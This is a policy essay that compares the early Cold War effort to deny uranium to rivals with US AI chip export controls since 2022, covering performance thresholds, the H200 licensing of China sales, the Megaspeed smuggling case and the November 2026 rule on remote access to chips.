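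The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946, and Leo Szilard had guessed six. According to the CIA, American intelligence had very little evidence when it predicted in October 1946 that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. All of these forecasts were too late, but Groves, who knew the most secrets, was wrong by the most. Gordin thinks that he gave too much weight to industry and logistics, his own speciality, and too little to what Stalin could extract from a ruined economy by terror. Unlike most other forecasters, Groves also knew about the Trust's hold on uranium, and he seems to have ignored Soviet espionage.

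He had identified the weak point himself. His December letter described Soviet ores as probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and Stalin did disregard them.

### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

The Soviet Union really was short of uranium at first. In May 1945 its main atomic laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. According to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021), the secret police, who ran the mines with prison labour, counted 430 tons of available ore that spring. Even at the best grade she gives for one Central Asian mine, that ore would have held only about 20 tons of oxide.

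Germany had far more, some of it from the Congo. Two Soviet physicists, Isaak Kikoin and Yuli Khariton, learned that a company had sent a large shipment to a town called Neustadt. They searched the ten towns of that name in the Soviet zone and found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a leather tannery in the last one. Soviet search teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium compounds in total. If most of this was oxide, it contained around 250 tons of uranium, so the Soviet Union already had more than twice Groves's minimum when he wrote his letter. Oleynikov calculates that this was enough to start both the first research reactor, which took 46 tons, and the first plutonium reactor, which took 150. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, believed the uranium saved the project a year.

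Ten days before Groves's letter, Czechoslovakia had signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of its uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin’s Bomb*, suggests that Soviet officials may have copied the Belgian agreement, which they knew about through espionage. Two months later the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that he hoped none of his country's uranium would go into weapons of mass destruction. Masaryk knew of the treaty, and his alarmed government demanded an explanation. Soviet miners then developed richer deposits across the border in Saxony that nobody had known about in August 1945. Groves's survey covered only known deposits, and uranium turned out to be fairly common.

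Much of the harm fell on people outside the two rival countries. German prisoners of war made up nearly half of the 7,966 workers at the Czech mines in 1948, and after the communist takeover that year the government sent convicts too, many of them political prisoners. Zeman argues that the uranium helped persuade Stalin to tie Czechoslovakia more closely to the Soviet Union. The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre of the Cold War* reports that American planners prepared to seize critical areas of the Congo by force if the Soviet Union overran Belgium.

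The Trust probably did delay the Soviet bomb. Mellor writes that a lack of uranium held the programme up in the first few years after the war, and the plutonium reactor did not work properly until the autumn of 1948, less than a year before the test. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the delay in months. Adding the year saved by German uranium to the 12 to 18 months saved by spies is also unsafe, because the Soviets could not build a bomb from a stolen design until they had plutonium.

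### Britain is shut out

The Trust depended on Britain, which the United States treated inconsistently. According to Smyth, Roosevelt agreed in the autumn of 1941 to a complete exchange of information with Britain. But American project leaders shared less as their project outgrew the British one. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored cooperation. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or give information to third parties unless both agreed. British scientists, including Fuchs, then joined the American project.

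State Department papers show that all the uranium the Trust obtained during the war went to the United States, which left Britain without a reserve, and that the British afterwards proposed an equal split. The British also told the Combined Policy Committee that they would open their own atomic research establishment, according to *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

Congress ended the exchange with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. A Senate committee had added what *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, calls a "draconian secrecy provision". The provision treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, and made no exception for Britain. The Quebec Agreement was secret, so most members of Congress did not know that the Act would breach it.

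Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Fuchs's confession in January 1950 helped to end talks on renewed cooperation, and Britain and the United States resumed full cooperation only in July 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain might have wanted its own weapon anyway, since it had announced its research plans before the act. But being cut off gave it a strong reason to go ahead alone, and American secrecy did not stop it, because British scientists had helped to design the American bomb.

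### From denial to a bargain

In his *Memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson* of April 1945, Groves said that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and greatly improve the chances of peace. The most serious attempt to use the lead in this way came in the spring of 1946, when a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium. *Restricted Data* compares the plan to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that it would have allowed no country the bomb, and notes that it relied on controlling materials rather than on secrecy. The Soviet Union rejected the version Washington put to the United Nations, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working.

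After the Soviet and British tests, withholding nuclear technology from other countries made less sense. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered them help with nuclear power and research in exchange for international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to provide both the help and the supervision. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

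The trade also helped some countries towards a bomb. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules for selling nuclear goods. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have the bomb, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today, though alliances and the cost of a bomb are part of the reason.

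### Uranium and AI chips

AI chip production is even more concentrated than nuclear equipment production. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each type of good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain. The Trust's share of uranium depended on where people had happened to look for it, and a few years of prospecting undid it. A rival that wants its own chips has to build an industry, which takes longer than prospecting, though it too can ignore the cost.

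Detection is harder to compare. Uranium oxide can sit unnoticed in a tannery, and chips are easy to hide too. Reactors and large data centres are harder to hide because they are big and produce or use a great deal of power. Belfield expects that a training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. But an inspector who finds a large data centre cannot tell from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. A successful bomb test can also be detected from its fallout, as American aircraft did within days of the Soviet test, whereas a developer can finish a model without telling anyone.

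In 1944 the Trust could buy every ton of uranium on offer with little harm to others, since there was almost no civilian demand. Chip controls reduce American companies' sales and deprive hospitals, banks and universities abroad of computing power. In this respect chips are more like nuclear technology after 1953, when other countries wanted reactors. Civilian demand makes denial more harmful, but it also gives the leader something to offer in a bargain.

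The analogy between uranium and chips is weakest on how long a stock stays useful. Natural uranium takes billions of years to decay, and the amount a bomb needs depends mostly on physics, so the uranium in the tannery's barrels would be as useful now as it was in 1945. Chips wear out, and newer ones outperform them. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a stock of chips that can train a frontier model today could supply only a fifth of the computation for a frontier run next year. A country that wants to keep up must therefore keep buying chips, which gives the supplier leverage that the Trust never had over uranium already delivered.

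As algorithms improve, old chips can train models of a fixed level of danger with far fewer chips than before, so a stock of them can grow more dangerous even after it has fallen behind the frontier.

A dangerous AI model is also easier to duplicate than a bomb. Each additional bomb requires more uranium or plutonium, but a developer can copy a model's file and run the copy on far fewer chips than it needed for training. IAEA inspectors can measure a country's plutonium and check the total against its declarations. There is no comparable way to count copies of a file, so AI inspectors would have to catch a dangerous model before its training was complete.

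## US controls on AI chips since 2022

Chip controls limit the hardware developers can train on, so they act before a dangerous model exists. The current US controls date from 7 October 2022. They cover both AI chips and the machines that make chips, but most of the debate has been about the chips, especially those of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them.

### How the rules measure a chip

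An AI chip can work with numbers of different lengths, and it performs about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. A designer could therefore make the same chip look fast or slow by choosing which speed to quote. BIS avoids this by multiplying the speed by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives the total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second (in trillions)} \times \text{bit length}$$

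Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Its 8-bit speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second gives the same result. The main threshold is 4,800. BIS probably chose it to cover Nvidia's previous flagship, the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992.

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included this condition because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly when they train a large model together. Nvidia reduced this rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. An H800 still did arithmetic as fast as an H100. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the base model for its well-known R1.

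In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition. That alone would have left an easy way around the rule, because a designer could divide a powerful chip into several weaker ones and join them together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density:

$$\text{Performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia cut it into quarters, each would have a TPP of about 3,950 but the same density. The rule restricts any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so the quarters would need licences too. A designer can stay under the density limit only by spreading a chip's processing power over more silicon, which is expensive.

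Nvidia did this with its next chip for China, the H20. It is as large as an H100 but has a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions begins. But neither measure took memory into account, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. This matters because a chip running a model for users spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sale to China |
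|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Blocked April to July 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The thresholds apply to each chip and do not limit how many a buyer can order. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), three Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that complies with the rules. If each card has a TPP just under 2,400, the order has as much total processing performance as about 450,000 H200s, though training a large model on the weaker cards would be much harder.

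### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule still gives the US government authority over these shipments. It covers a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC uses American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip it makes. A covered chip that also exceeds the thresholds needs a US licence to go to China, regardless of who designed it. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing access to the American tools it depends on. Soon after the 2022 rule appeared, TSMC suspended advanced production for Biren, a Chinese chip designer.

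In December 2024 BIS used the same rule to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The restriction covered every type then in production, including those from South Korea. The Chinese company Huawei could have its processors made in China but could not get enough of this memory there.

### From denial to licensed sales

Until 2025 the controls mostly became tighter. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of advanced chips that about 120 countries could buy. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May 2025 but did not formally replace it. Feith (2026) says in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, that the older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had become part of the rule. Once enforcement stopped, subsidiaries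 in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, until BIS issued a clarification a year later. Feith suspects that a similar gap lets Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.

Policy on sales to China itself changed direction even faster. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and Nvidia reported a cost of $5.5 billion. In July the administration allowed the sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

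A BIS rule of January 2026 put that decision into effect. BIS had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. It now considers each one individually if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, according to JD Supra. That limit covers the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X but excludes Blackwell chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

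Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the conditions for exporting the chips to China. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips sent to China must be less than half that of the chips American customers have received. The exporter must certify that the order will not delay chips for American customers or take factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security, exclude military users, and identify remote users in China and seven other jurisdictions.

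These conditions protect American supply and are meant to keep chips from the Chinese military. None of them requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities. A Chinese laboratory can't improve its chances of a licence under the rule by making its AI safer, so the rule lacks the kind of bargain found in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Applications to send the same chips to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan therefore goes to the United States first, where it incurs a 25% import tariff that Trump imposed the day after BIS released the rule. The tariff looks like a way to collect his 25% without charging for an export licence. Members of Congress had already called the payment probably illegal in the *Congressional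 Letter on Nvidia AI Chips* (Office of Rep. Amo). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed that the government notify Congress 30 days before issuing such licences, as it does for arms sales.

### How many chips reached China

Licensing records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AMD received approval for at least 300,000, half of them for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military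 companies, so BIS evidently does not treat that label as proof of military use.

Far fewer chips have arrived. The records, dated 11 May, list the approved chips as not shipped. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China (Shepardson and Freifeld). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, one person told Reuters. That would put mainland China's total of licensed H200s at a few tens of thousands.

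Nvidia's accounts suggest that it sold somewhat more. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. James reports that each company has to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, so some of these chips are probably there.

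Two other people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each. Either the stockpile includes many chips that Nvidia did not count as licensed sales in that quarter, or the 600,000 figure is too high. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and gave no reason.

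By late 2026, Beijing was limiting H200 imports more tightly than Washington was limiting exports. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, to be used only for training, and wanted companies to run their finished models mainly on Chinese chips.

### Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

Supporters of the controls point to the size of the American lead. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip in June 2026, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. According to Huawei's roadmap, the 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 8,000, half the H100's.

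The difference in production is larger still. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which measure output in equivalents of the B300, a recent Nvidia chip. By these estimates, American companies would produce about 6.89 million in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1 to 2% as many. Huawei's output looks larger when counted in physical chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) puts it at 805,000 for 2025, but each of those chips is much less powerful than a B300.

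Feith argues for tight controls and chose his evidence accordingly, but Huawei's plans support his argument. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei's roadmap contains no chip that could compete with the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together, and China has plenty of electricity to run them, but this approach uses up scarce chips faster.

The H200 licences could have added a large amount of computing power in China, as their American critics argued, although Beijing has kept most of it out so far. A B300 performs about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H200, so 879,000 chips of the H200's class would equal roughly 350,000 B300s. That is more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year.

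### How far behind China is

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In November, US senators cited a Chinese lag of six to nine months.

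These estimates measure different things. Raschka and Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which approximates the US-China gap only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka also left out the stronger models that US labs have not released, so the gap between the best systems in each country is probably wider than three months.

Knowing exactly how far behind China is would not show how much of the lag the controls caused. That depends on how far behind Chinese companies would be if they could buy any chip they wanted, which nobody can observe. If China is six months behind, the controls account for all six months if Chinese companies would otherwise have drawn level, and for none if they would have been six months behind anyway because they started later or had less money.

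The lag is also a poor measure of China's chip shortage. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer with a tenth of the leader's hardware should be about a year behind. A six-month lag would correspond to a hardware gap of only about three to one. Chinese laboratories seem to be closer to the leader than one would expect from their hardware. They may be distilling American models, using smuggled or rented chips, or devoting most of their chips to a few large training runs. A laboratory that concentrates its chips in this way can release an impressive model and still have too few to run experiments or serve its customers.

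More direct evidence indicates that the shortage is real. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access to chips a major constraint. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. But according to Brookings, the Chinese company Zhipu later produced its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, so Chinese hardware is now usable for such work.

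By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers clearly want far more of these chips than they can get, but the United States had already been licensing H200 exports to China for months, so part of the increase is probably due to Beijing's import limits.

The controls have probably reduced the amount of AI that Chinese companies can train and run, but the evidence does not support a specific estimate of the delay in months.

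### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics of the controls argue that a short delay does not justify the harm to American chip companies and the benefit to Chinese ones. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that chip companies fund each new generation with sales of the last, and that the American market alone may be too small to sustain them. It also argues that Chinese companies had little reason to buy Huawei's worse chips while they could buy Nvidia's, but the controls left them no alternative. Nvidia makes the same argument. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that its share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

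ITIF's evidence is mixed. In May 2025 it cited analysts who expected Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, to match the H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost. A year later, a newer Huawei chip still fell short of the H100. ITIF also calls the H20 comparable to the H100, but while their memory is roughly comparable, the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing power. The lost revenue has not visibly held back Nvidia, which became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. American AI developers were short of chips at the time, so Nvidia could sell elsewhere much of what it did not send to China. The argument about revenue would be stronger if demand outside China fell.

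Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. ITIF's own figures support him. China set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, both before the 2022 rule, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American export controls. But those industries also show that China can catch up in a field it prioritizes, and the controls may still have made it move faster in chips.

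In 2025 Huawei could not make enough chips to meet domestic demand, and AI Frontiers reports that analysts expected its output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more high-bandwidth memory. The customers it gains from the controls can therefore do little to increase its production at present. They may do more over several years, by giving investors confidence to build factories and programmers a reason to learn Huawei's software. ITIF itself argues that it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish", and so supports restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

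Huawei's shortage also weakens the case for selling H200s to keep China dependent on American technology. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imports add to China's computing power without taking customers away from it. Beijing would have to approve imports large enough to take away its customers, and it has withheld that approval. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that limited sales even help China replace Nvidia, because they relieve the shortage while Chinese companies move to domestic chips.

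Buying American chips does not commit the buyer to American AI. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers. It contrasts Nvidia chips, which can run either Chinese or American models, with Huawei's 5G networks, whose customers had to take the software along with the equipment.

Frequent rule changes create their own problems. Nvidia designed the H20 to be legal, lost permission to sell it and regained it within about three months. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a comment published by the British think tank Chatham House, argues that such reversals make it hard for suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The reversals also give Chinese companies a reason to avoid depending on American chips even when they can buy them legally, so unpredictable controls may encourage substitution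 more than strict ones would.

Chip scarcity could also affect safety by encouraging methods that save computing power. The Chatham House comment attributes DeepSeek's success partly to better memory management, which it developed while short of chips. DeepSeek has published much of its work, and methods like these make dangerous models cheaper for everyone. It is uncertain how much of this the controls caused, since every AI company wants to reduce its computing costs.

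### Beijing's objections

China first objected through a legal complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, arguing that the controls discriminated against it and broke the rules of open trade. The United States replied that the controls concerned national security, which it considers outside the WTO's authority. Chinese officials have since repeatedly accused Washington of using security as a pretext to hold back China's development.

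When American chips became available again, Beijing objected to depending on them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling the chip, which Nvidia denied. In January 2026 customs officers temporarily stopped clearing H200s, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Mayer Brown. The suspicion of tracking has some basis, because a bill in Congress would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips, and the licensing conditions require exporters to tell BIS who uses the chips.

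China's protests against the controls are consistent with its restrictions on the chips when they become available. Washington blocked the H20 with little warning and could do the same to any other chip Chinese companies came to rely on.

### Does the case depend on superintelligence?

The value of a short delay depends partly on how fast AI is improving, as Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in January 2026. They wrote that if AI is approaching superintelligence, the United States should restrict every part of the chip supply chain as tightly as it can enforce. Brookings accepted this reasoning in February but reached the opposite conclusion, because it judged that AI scaling had "hit a wall" and was producing only modest gains.

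The plateau on which Brookings based its case for looser controls did not last, though rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is close. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

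METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. This contribution takes a lot of computing power, both to run the models and to run their experiments. If it keeps growing, a country with few chips could fall further behind in algorithms as well as hardware, and the controls would have a larger effect than when people did most of the research.

A larger American lead would not determine how the United States used it. Feith calls Anthropic's Mythos model a warning about AI's power in cyberattacks and argues that tight export controls are compatible with light regulation at home. His recommendations include six bills and closer oversight of BIS, but none would require safety tests of American models.

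## Smuggled chips, rented data centres and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot get an export licence for advanced chips has two other ways to use them. It can buy chips smuggled into China, which breaks US law, or it can rent chips in another country over a network, which was usually legal under US law until November 2026. Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, has become the best-known test of whether the United States can find and stop smuggling. The Megaspeed scandal broke a few weeks before Washington began to regulate renting.

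### Two investigations of Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers to check on its shipments, and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

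Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025 and learned of the American one only on the day of that visit, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement by the country's Ministry of Home Affairs. Its police were investigating suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers, not illegal exports to China as such, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere.

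To find out, they needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to. The ministry complains that Supermicro, an American server maker, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence of an offence by Alice Huang. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they warned her and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

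In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, which sold the servers, and two other men with diverting them to China. On 8 December they added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant in an indictment that also names Megaspeed. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

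Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his own companies to conceal who had ordered them. The conspirators allegedly diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), and kept non-working replicas to show American inspectors after the real machines had left. Megaspeed was only one of the alleged beneficiaries, so its share of the $2.5 billion is unclear. Liaw is awaiting trial. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the Justice Department describes Shao and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, as fugitives.

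Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. In November it said that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations (Constantin 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*), and it hired an American law firm to count its chips. In December 2025 it had argued that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, and Nvidia says the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025. But an inspection mainly shows what is on the site that day. If prosecutors are right about the replicas, an inspector could have counted a full set of servers after the working ones had been removed. This possibility makes clean inspections weaker evidence, but it does not show that anyone deceived the inspectors who visited Megaspeed.

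The case became a national scandal because of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In November 2026 he admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation and whom some US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. By early December the allegations and the findings stood as follows:

| Question | Allegation or suspicion | Finding so far |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal shipments to China | Prosecutors allege that about $2.5 billion worth of servers went there | No trial yet |
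| Megaspeed's part in them | Prosecutors allege that some of the servers were for Megaspeed and its customers | BIS found a risk of diversion; Singapore is still investigating |
| Alice Huang and Singapore law | Police suspected false declarations | Insufficient evidence of an offence; police say she misinformed them about her role |
| Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence | Some US officials suspect a connection; Beijing denies it | No public finding |
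| Jensen Huang and US law | Lawmakers asked whether he knowingly helped the diversion | The Justice Department says it has no evidence that he broke the law |

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that they had diverted any, as Bot Mutiny points out in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing took effect in late November 2026, 17 months after the visit to Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company long before then, so the listing probably mainly affects other suppliers.

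### How much smuggling matters

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the estimates have wide ranges. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

The indictment provides a rough check on whether such numbers are plausible. In the autumn of 2025, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China. If the allegedly diverted servers were like this, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 of them, containing 67,000 chips. Those chips would have roughly the processing power of 27,000 Nvidia B300s, or between a sixth and two fifths of the output that the Institute for Progress expects from Huawei in 2026. The prosecutors may be wrong about the amount, and the servers may have held other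 chips. But a single scheme of this size would be large enough to matter, and a few like it would bring the total close to Grunewald and Fist's median.

What would perfect enforcement have achieved? If a third of China's compute is smuggled, as in Epoch AI's median estimate, China has 1.5 times as much as it would have without smuggling. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Algorithmic progress would then make up for the loss of the smuggled chips in

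$$8 \times \log_2 1.5 \approx 5 \text{ months.}$$

At Epoch AI's faster rate of tenfold a year, it would take only two months. This average may understate how much smuggled chips matter if the best Chinese laboratories get most of them. Even so, ending smuggling would gain months rather than years.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese companies could also get access to advanced chips without smuggling, because of two gaps in the rules.

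In June 2026, BIS closed the narrower gap, which had opened when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Its guidance confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to buy Nvidia's newest chips.

That guidance dealt with buying chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them from someone else. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the customer receives only the results of a calculation, not hardware, software or technology. This made sense when the worry was a foreign army getting hold of a machine, but it left a large gap for AI, because a developer that trains a model on rented chips can download the finished weights and run them anywhere.

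Rented chips have one advantage over smuggled ones for the country that wants to restrict AI. The owner of a data centre can cut a tenant off and may be able to see roughly what the tenant is doing, while smuggled chips are out of that country's reach.

### What the rule of 19 November requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applied at once and the public could comment afterwards. BIS issued it, but according to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and ordered its release.

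BIS regulates the chip's use rather than treating its rental as an export, so the duty to get a licence falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chip, not on the tenant. That party needs a licence if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. The requirement applies worldwide. It also covers a data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts renting them to Chinese ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

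"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. At about 15,800 for each H100, the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips.}$$

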